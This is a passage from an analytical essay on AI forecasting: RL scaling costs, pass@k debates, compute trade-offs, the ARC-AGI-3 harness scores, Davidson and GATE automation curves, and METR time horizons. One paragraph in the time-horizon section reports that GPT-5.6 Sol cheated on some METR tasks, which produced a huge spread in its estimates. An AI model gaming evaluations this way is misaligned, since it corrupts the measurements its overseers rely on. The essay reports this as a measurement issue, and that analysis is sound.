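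Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. Pretraining on all kinds of text improved models in thousands of areas that nobody had targeted, so a higher score on one test was a sign of progress elsewhere. He expects test scores to become a weaker sign of broad progress as companies rely more on reinforcement learning. If he's right, forecasters can infer less about general ability from a given benchmark gain.

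### What reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from the same month, Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, to estimate the returns to each kind of compute. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A chart for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much.

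Companies could make such increases because they started with almost no reinforcement learning compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the company was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025.

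Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch AI points out that Khatri and colleagues' best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common alternative, although at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. Doubling the slope halves the orders of magnitude of compute needed for a given gain, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

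### Does it add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is:

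$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Imagine a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves one of them in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But if the model gets 128 attempts at each problem and needs only one to succeed, the original model would score 96% on average and the new one 50%.

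Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On a maths test called Minerva, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems than the trained version within 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers found valid reasoning for 24 of 25 of the hardest school maths questions that the original model solved.

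In the paper's own training runs, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems the model could solve.

Studies of longer or differently organised training disagree with Yue and colleagues. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours and found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can also take a model beyond its starting point. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used about six times as much compute as ProRL, but they measured average pass rates, which can rise whether or not a model learns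 to solve anything new. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would let the trained model overtake the original.

More recent achievements don't settle the question either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The model can't have copied an existing proof, because there wasn't one. But testing whether reinforcement learning made the proof possible would require sampling the same model as it was before that training, possibly an enormous number of times.

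This disagreement affects what forecasters can predict from pretraining loss. If Yue and colleagues' result holds at large scale, pretraining sets the range of problems a model can solve, and reinforcement learning determines how much of that range is usable. Loss could then still indicate a ceiling on capability. If longer reinforcement learning extends the range, pretraining sets no such ceiling, and forecasters need a separate estimate of what reinforcement learning adds.

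Even in the first case, the increase in reliability matters, because a person who can't check the answers has little use for a model that is right once in 128 attempts.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

Repeated attempts are one way to substitute inference compute for training compute. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how far developers could take this substitution with the models of that time.

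| Type of task | Increase in compute per use, in orders of magnitude | Training compute saved, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 1 to 2 | About 1 |
| Tasks with steps of reasoning or easier subtasks | 2 to 3 | About 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

They had seen the last of these rates only in programming and formal mathematics. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, cutting the training compute a capability needs by one or two orders of magnitude makes it arrive 1.4 to 2.9 years earlier. Capabilities on tasks that are easy to check arrive four to six years earlier.

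Such large increases are possible because a single use takes so little compute compared with training. A network with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token to run. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 120N² FLOP, so the inference compute per token is about 0.18 times the square root of the training compute. Chinchilla takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token to run and took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

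Whether it is worth training a smaller model and using more compute per task depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^15 FLOP to complete a task. A smaller model takes 10^24 FLOP to train but needs about 32 times as much compute per task to do equally well. The smaller model uses less compute in total up to about 300 million tasks, and more after that. The smaller model is therefore the better choice for a few important research projects, but a transformative system that replaces much of the workforce would pass 300 million tasks quickly.

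The exchange also has limits. When Villalobos and Atkinson trained programs to play the board game Hex, extra search could replace some training at low levels of skill, but programs approaching perfect play needed both. The researchers also expected combinations of techniques to save no more than two or three orders of magnitude in general, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with one another.

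Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that inference compute helps most when developers choose how to use it based on each question's difficulty. With the same total FLOP, a smaller model could outperform one 14 times larger on problems where it already had some success. That initial success rate matters because, with a perfect checker, a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of success, while one that succeeds once in a million needs about 690,000.

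*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The best way to spend inference compute depended on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the separate model that scored its reasoning, so forecasters can't apply a single exchange rate between training and inference compute to every task.

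### Do the higher costs of inference last?

Ord calculates that o1-style training let a model productively use about 30 times as much reasoning, and that this longer reasoning produced most of the improvement. He expects further progress to depend on still more inference. Since inference costs money every time someone uses the model, while training is a one-off cost, this would make each new level of ability more expensive to use.

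Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often require long outputs, but argues that the cost of any particular ability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At those rates, an ability that first costs 30 times too much would become affordable in about one and a half to two years.

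*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen very quickly. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained by distillation, which tend to be more brittle in other uses. Elsewhere, Epoch suggests that a compute shortage could raise the price of the best models even while efficiency improves.

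Some of the increase in cost comes from models doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from spending more because a model can now do a longer one, which would also cost more if a person did it. Redwood Research estimates that the best models attempt tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. Since half the attempts fail, each success costs about 6% of the human cost, plus the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

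Ord mostly describes the price of the best available ability when it first appears, while Epoch AI mostly describes how the price of that ability changes afterwards. A forecast of the first AI system that can do a month of research should therefore allow for a very large inference budget, and a forecast of when such systems transform the economy should add the time it takes for the price to fall.

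### GPT-5 and the size of the final training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows that training compute can be a misleading guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, despite being better at many useful tasks. If OpenAI had continued its earlier trend of increasing compute about a hundredfold with each generation, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

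According to Epoch AI, reasoning techniques let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, developers could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI cautions that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

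Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, cutting pretraining compute tenfold raises the reducible loss by about 50%. A forecaster who knew only the loss, or only the compute of the final run, could therefore have predicted that the newer model would be worse.

GPT-5 probably still took more total compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research and development compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. There is also no agreed way to count a large model that writes training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI expected final training runs to start growing again, because companies could not keep increasing reinforcement learning so quickly once it was a large part of the total.

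### One model with two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and manages what the model can remember.

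ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. The scores and total costs at each level of reasoning effort were:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
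| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More inference compute can't explain the difference between the harnesses. The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level of effort, and on games that Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting with either harness, perhaps because a model that works out a game sooner wastes fewer moves. (Cost in dollars is only a rough guide to FLOP.)

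OpenAI had found the cause in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth.

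The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. That is a large improvement, but press coverage widely compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness. The Next Web also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level, so changing the harness can also raise the scores of models that OpenAI didn't make.

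A forecaster extending a trend needs scores from the same harness. But an employer will use whichever harness works best, so the higher score may better indicate what the system can do at work. Neither score measures work directly, and ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

### Repairing the accounting

The simplest approach is to add up the compute from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. This assumes that a FLOP adds the same capability wherever developers use it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, shows the problem. Its reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues' figures. Adding this raises the total by less than 0.02 orders of magnitude, which would move a forecast by about eight days if effective compute grew fivefold a year.

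A forecaster can instead give each kind of compute its own term. Ord combines his own estimates with earlier ones and suggests that 100 times as much pretraining is worth about the same as 1,000 times as much inference or a million times as much reinforcement learning. If developers multiply pretraining by p, inference by i and reinforcement learning by r, the equivalent increase m in pretraining compute is then:

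$$\log_{10} m = \log_{10} p + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} i + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_{10} r$$

Ten times as much reinforcement learning and three times as much inference would together have about the same effect as 4.5 times as much pretraining. Better algorithms might double the slope that Ord estimates for reinforcement learning, in which case the same increases would have the effect of almost ten times as much pretraining.

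This formula adds the three effects together, but they probably interact, since reinforcement learning lets a model benefit from very long reasoning, and a larger model has a higher plateau. The formula also assumes constant rates, but Khatri's curves flatten and the exchange in Hex disappears near perfect play. Estimating the interactions would take data on reinforcement learning that AI companies rarely publish.

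The third repair keeps a single quantity, effective compute, and treats the new techniques as better algorithms. If reasoning training lets a model reach the same capability with a tenth of the pretraining compute, the forecaster multiplies effective compute by ten. This is easy to add to an existing model such as Cotra's. But it assumes that the reduction is the same for every task, including the transformative ones, when most of the evidence comes from maths and programming.

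The forecaster also has to decide whether the saving will happen again. Suppose a capability requires ten orders of magnitude more effective compute, and effective compute grows fivefold a year, so the wait is 14.3 years. A single tenfold saving shortens it to 12.9 years. If the forecaster instead assumes a further tenfold saving every year, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year and the wait is 5.9 years.

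## What do models assume that set the compute requirement by judgement?

Counting new techniques as better algorithms changes how fast effective compute grows, but a forecaster still needs a figure for how much is required. Some forecasters choose that figure by judgement and put most of their work into modelling the years before AI reaches it. Tom Davidson and Epoch AI also replace the single threshold with a curve, so that the share of human work AI can do rises with effective compute.

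### Davidson's two numbers

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily do all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

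*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a best guess that, with 2020 algorithms, it takes 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do every cognitive task and 10^32 FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of them. The paper calls this difference of four orders of magnitude the effective FLOP gap. It interpolates to get the requirements for shares between 20% and 100%.

Davidson takes the larger number mostly from Cotra. For his simulations, he starts with her distribution and raises the requirement by one order of magnitude, because doing all cognitive tasks is more demanding than having a transformative effect. He also assigns a 4% probability, rather than her 10%, to needing more compute than evolution used. Any error in the biological anchors therefore carries over into his model.

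For the gap, he collects several weak pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of AI in 2023 | A model with 300 times the training compute, about 10^27 FLOP, still couldn't do 20% of tasks | Less than 9 |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and two more steps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size | A brain ten times larger might add 120 IQ points, and a network ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
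| Partial automation | Splitting a job between people and AI is difficult, so AI that can usefully do part of it may nearly be able to do all of it | Smaller |
| Horizon length | Training on tasks of a few seconds might be enough for 20% of tasks, while the rest need training on tasks of a month | More than 5 |

(Davidson also gives a looser upper bound, the distance from a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP to 10^36. He prints it as 7.5 orders of magnitude, but it comes to 11.5.)

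The brain-size estimate is especially fragile. It starts from data suggesting that a 10% larger brain adds about five IQ points, then applies that step 24 times. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. He also points out that it leaves out how uneven AI's abilities are. A system that is far better than people at some tasks and hopeless at others could automate a lot of work long before it could do everything, which would widen the gap. His figure of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between conflicting estimates, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

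### How the gap affects both speed and date

Davidson estimates that human investment alone would increase the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. But AI would be doing part of the research by then. If AI does a share x of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research goes at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the tasks. With unlimited copies of the AI, Davidson's best guess is 1/(1 − x)³, which is eight times as fast at the same share.

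A simplified version shows what this does to the timing. Suppose the share rises in a straight line from 20% to 100% across a gap of G orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would with human investment alone. The average of 1 − x across the gap is 0.4, so:

$$\text{years to cross} = \frac{0.4\,G}{0.5} = 0.8\,G$$

A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes 3.2 years instead of eight, which is 2.5 times faster. Davidson's simulations also give a speedup of about 2.5. His full model includes more bottlenecks, so in his best-guess scenario crossing the gap takes about 12 years without automation and five with it. When he ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was 2.9 years.

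A wider gap makes the transition slower but can also make it finish sooner. In the simplified version, if the gap widens by one order of magnitude while the requirement for full automation stays fixed, AI can automate 20% of tasks two years earlier. Going from there to full automation takes 0.8 years longer, so full automation arrives 1.2 years earlier, because partly capable systems have had more time to speed up research. In Davidson's model, these systems also attract investment sooner, because investment surges once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks.

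If the forecaster instead keeps the 20% point fixed, each extra order of magnitude in the gap delays full automation by 0.8 years. A forecaster who learns that AI can do more than expected can conclude either that the gap is wide or that the whole curve belongs at lower compute. Only the second conclusion lowers the compute requirement for full automation.

Davidson uses nearly the same distribution for the compute requirement as Cotra, but his median date for full automation is 2043, ten years before the date he gives for her model. The difference comes from automation, higher spending on training runs, and the option to replace some training with inference compute. In his sensitivity analysis, the requirement has the largest effect on how long the transition takes, followed by the gap.

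### GATE's curve

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts a similar curve inside a model of the whole economy, in which automation raises output and some of that output pays for more AI. The share of tasks that AI can automate is:

$$f(C) = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log_{10} C - (\log_{10} T - \Delta)}{\Delta}$$

- C is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for inference. By default, a hundredfold increase in inference compute counts as a tenfold increase in training compute.
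- T is the requirement for automating every task. The default is 10^36.5 FLOP, and users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41.
- f₀ is the share that AI can automate at the start, which is 10% by default.
- Δ is the gap in orders of magnitude.

The formula applies while C is between T/10^Δ and T. Below that range the share stays at f₀, and above it the share is 100%.

Epoch AI sets Δ as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and T. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the default fraction is 0.55, so Δ is about 5.9. The share of tasks therefore stays at 10% until about 10^30.6 FLOP, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude. At 10^33 FLOP it is 47%. (One heading in the paper gives the fraction as 0.52, which would move the start of the rise by only a third of an order of magnitude.)

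GATE's value of T and Davidson's requirement both come from Cotra's report. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both models as using the biological anchors method for the requirement, so the similarity of their numbers isn't independent confirmation. The requirements also differ somewhat in scope, since Davidson's covers cognitive tasks and GATE's covers all labour, including manual work.

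The base years also seem mismatched. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms and mentions no conversion. If algorithms improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a rate GATE cites, the same requirement would be two orders of magnitude lower in GATE's units.

Epoch AI bases the starting share of 10% on two indirect estimates. One is inferred from the share of world output that people spend on computing. The other comes from economists' estimates of how much the mix of tasks in production changed between 1987 and 2017.

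The researchers write that they "only have weak evidence" for the gap. They cite studies, including Davidson's, suggesting that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. They then calculate that on current trends the largest training run will grow by five orders of magnitude in a decade, to about 10^30.5 FLOP, and start the rise in automation near there. The curve therefore depends on a guess about dates, so GATE can't provide independent evidence about when automation will start to rise.

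### A trillion times more compute

Daniel Kokotajlo, who replaced Cotra's anchors with his own estimates, also has a more direct way to estimate the compute requirement. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he asks readers to imagine that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016. Projects such as GPT-3 and AlphaStar, which used 10^23 FLOP in reality, could then have used 10^35. He asks how likely it is that someone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020.

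The answer is the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough with 2020 algorithms, so it gives one point on the distribution of requirements. To help readers form a view, Kokotajlo sketches five projects:

- a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of games and the text of the internet
- a language model with 10^17 parameters, whose copies divide large tasks among themselves
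- a simulation of evolution, which would have to be a million times more efficient than the natural process Cotra estimated
- an engineering system that tries out about a million variations of a design in detailed simulations
- a search through simulated brains, modelled neuron by neuron

He found it hard to imagine all of these failing and answered 90%. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%.

He uses a more cautious answer of 80% to show how this changes the date. If the distribution below 10^35 FLOP keeps its shape, every cumulative probability there rises by a factor of 1.6. The chance of transformative AI by a little after 2040 then goes from 30% in Cotra's model to 48%, which moves the median from about 2050 to about 2040.

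The thought experiment doesn't ask about smaller amounts of compute, so the forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Someone could be 90% sure that 10^35 FLOP is enough and still think that anything below 10^34 has no chance. Their forecast for the next decade would then be later than Cotra's, even though they are more confident that 10^35 is enough.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applied the idea of the simulated-brain project to a smaller animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. He calculated that running 100 generations of 100 simulated worm brains for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3. He asked why, if the method could produce something as capable as a person, nobody had used it to produce something as capable as a worm.

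Kokotajlo replied that worms are probably harder to simulate per neuron, perhaps by a factor of 100 or 1,000, because their genes can specify each neuron individually. Shah answered that simulating a worm would still cost only $300 if the factor were 100. Neither had checked the research on worms, so the question remained open. Kokotajlo already considered the simulated brain the least likely of the five projects to work, though he gave it more than an even chance.

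Shah objected more broadly that the sketch leaves out too much. Researchers would have to decide how to connect the neurons and feed in information, and searching through all the options could use up even 10^35 FLOP. He also doubted that people could reproduce something as complex as the brain with so little compute, since human designs are rarely much better than evolution's.

Having five projects helps less than it seems to, because some of them could fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, all five would fail only 3% of the time. But Kokotajlo later gave perhaps a 20% chance that the scaling trend would level off within about six orders of magnitude, and thought that both the language model and the game player would probably fail if it did.

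The answer is still a judgement, but it depends partly on the same anchors and scaling laws that the question seems to leave out. Among the projects, the game player is as large as a brain, the simulated evolution starts from Cotra's estimate, and the hopes for the language model depend on extrapolating its loss.

### Testing a curve before full automation

A single threshold is hard to test before AI reaches it. At the growth rate in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the largest training runs had covered about six of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude by 2026. Suppose a forecaster had put 40% of their probability on requirements within that range and 90% on 10^35 FLOP or less. Since nobody has built transformative AI, they should drop the 40% and rescale the rest, which lowers the 90% only to 83%.

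A curve can be tested much sooner. With GATE's defaults, AI can't automate any additional tasks until effective compute reaches 10^30.6 FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, as the essay estimates, that happens in late 2029, or in 2027 if developers use as much inference compute as GATE allows. A clear rise in the share of all work that AI can do before effective compute reaches that level would count against the default curve.

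Davidson used an observation to rule out some curves, discarding simulations in which AI in 2023 could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks in 2023. GATE starts from 10% in 2025, but its figure includes work that computers took over decades ago. People need to agree on which tasks count before anyone can check a curve against data.

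Even with a clear definition, early measurements would be a poor guide to how much compute AI would need to do every task. Suppose researchers found that AI could do 20% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP and 30% at 10^31, with the second figure uncertain by five points either way. If the true figure is 35%, a straight line reaches 100% at about 10^35 FLOP. If it is 25%, the line reaches 100% only at 10^46.

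The line may not be straight either. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the share of AI research that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. On the standard S-curve, going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more orders of magnitude than going from 50% to 90%. On a straight line it takes less than a quarter as many. Data from the middle of the curve can't easily distinguish the two. (One copy of METR's note makes the share depend on effective compute and the other on software efficiency alone, which would remove hardware from this step.)

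Nobody appears to have fitted Davidson's or GATE's curve to 2026 data on automated work. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an index of its forecasting research, lists no new fit of GATE through July 2026. The available data mostly concern AI research, and much of it is judgement too. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides that research into more than 60 tasks and gives its authors' ratings, from 0 to 5, of how far current AI automates each one. Repeating the ratings as models improve could give a slope, but one set gives only one point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures that companies could track because, it argues, existing ones don't capture how much work AI does in practice.

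Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, begins a later post by citing Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. If research had sped up eightfold, the formula 1/(1 − x) would put the automated share at 87.5%. But people can merge much more code without making discoveries faster, especially if they are waiting for experiments to finish. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

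## Can forecasters extrapolate measured capability instead of loss?

Davidson and Epoch AI had to guess most of the curve that turns effective compute into automated work. A forecaster can instead measure what successive AI systems can do and extend the trend. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index both allow this without knowledge of a model's loss or training compute. The forecaster still needs a bridging assumption, now about how high a transformative system would score.

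### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, mainly reporting it at a 50% success rate. METR now uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate.

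Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a tenth of h if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour.

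An AI system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works, and these systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them at the same time.

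### How fast the horizon is growing

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came next, at about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

The speed of the trend depends on the year the fit starts. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software industry, extends one line fitted from 2019 and another fitted from 2023 until they reach tasks that take a skilled worker a month (167 hours) or a year (2,000 hours). The table shows the same calculation for METR's three doubling times, starting from Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours.

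| Models in the fit | Doubling time | From 12 hours to a work-month | From 12 hours to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 years | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The choice between these rows depends on why growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. Raising that share produces the one-off gain that Ord described. If that gain explains the faster trend, the fit since 2024 is a poor guide to the next few years, even though it matches the most recent models best.

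### Where the measurements become unreliable

METR has few tasks long enough to test the best systems. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. METR timed people on just five of those 31. It therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near that limit, small choices have large effects. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

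Better performance can even lower the estimated horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% success up to longer task lengths.

The recorded task lengths are uncertain too. METR finds that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

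Cheating caused the widest spread in time-horizon estimates. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to about a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR said these figures were not robust. Nguyen and Fithian's account of the time-horizon chart ends with Claude Mythos in May.

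The horizon has grown far more since 2019 than any of these errors could explain, but the data can't reliably rank models released close together. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. METR (2026), a post by one of the method's main authors, likewise cautions that many people overstate the precision of METR's measurements.

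Nguyen and Fithian also question whether a tenfold increase in the horizon always represents the same gain in ability. METR's model assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. They re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, estimating that relationship from the data instead, and found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

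Their model also estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability even where the minutes are wrong. This is less helpful for forecasting when AI will handle month-long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks beyond the current range. Another flat stretch would bring month-long tasks sooner than the trend implies, and a steep one would delay them.

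### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human time at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical techniques for comparing students who took different exams. The model's predicted score on a benchmark is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

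C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A fitting program estimates all these numbers together. It can compare two models that share no benchmarks by using other models that were tested on both models' benchmarks.

Adding ten to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and it has no natural unit either. Epoch AI sets both by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which used the index to measure how far academic papers lag behind the best models. A point is therefore one-twentieth of the difference between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 180 isn't 20% more capable than one at 150.

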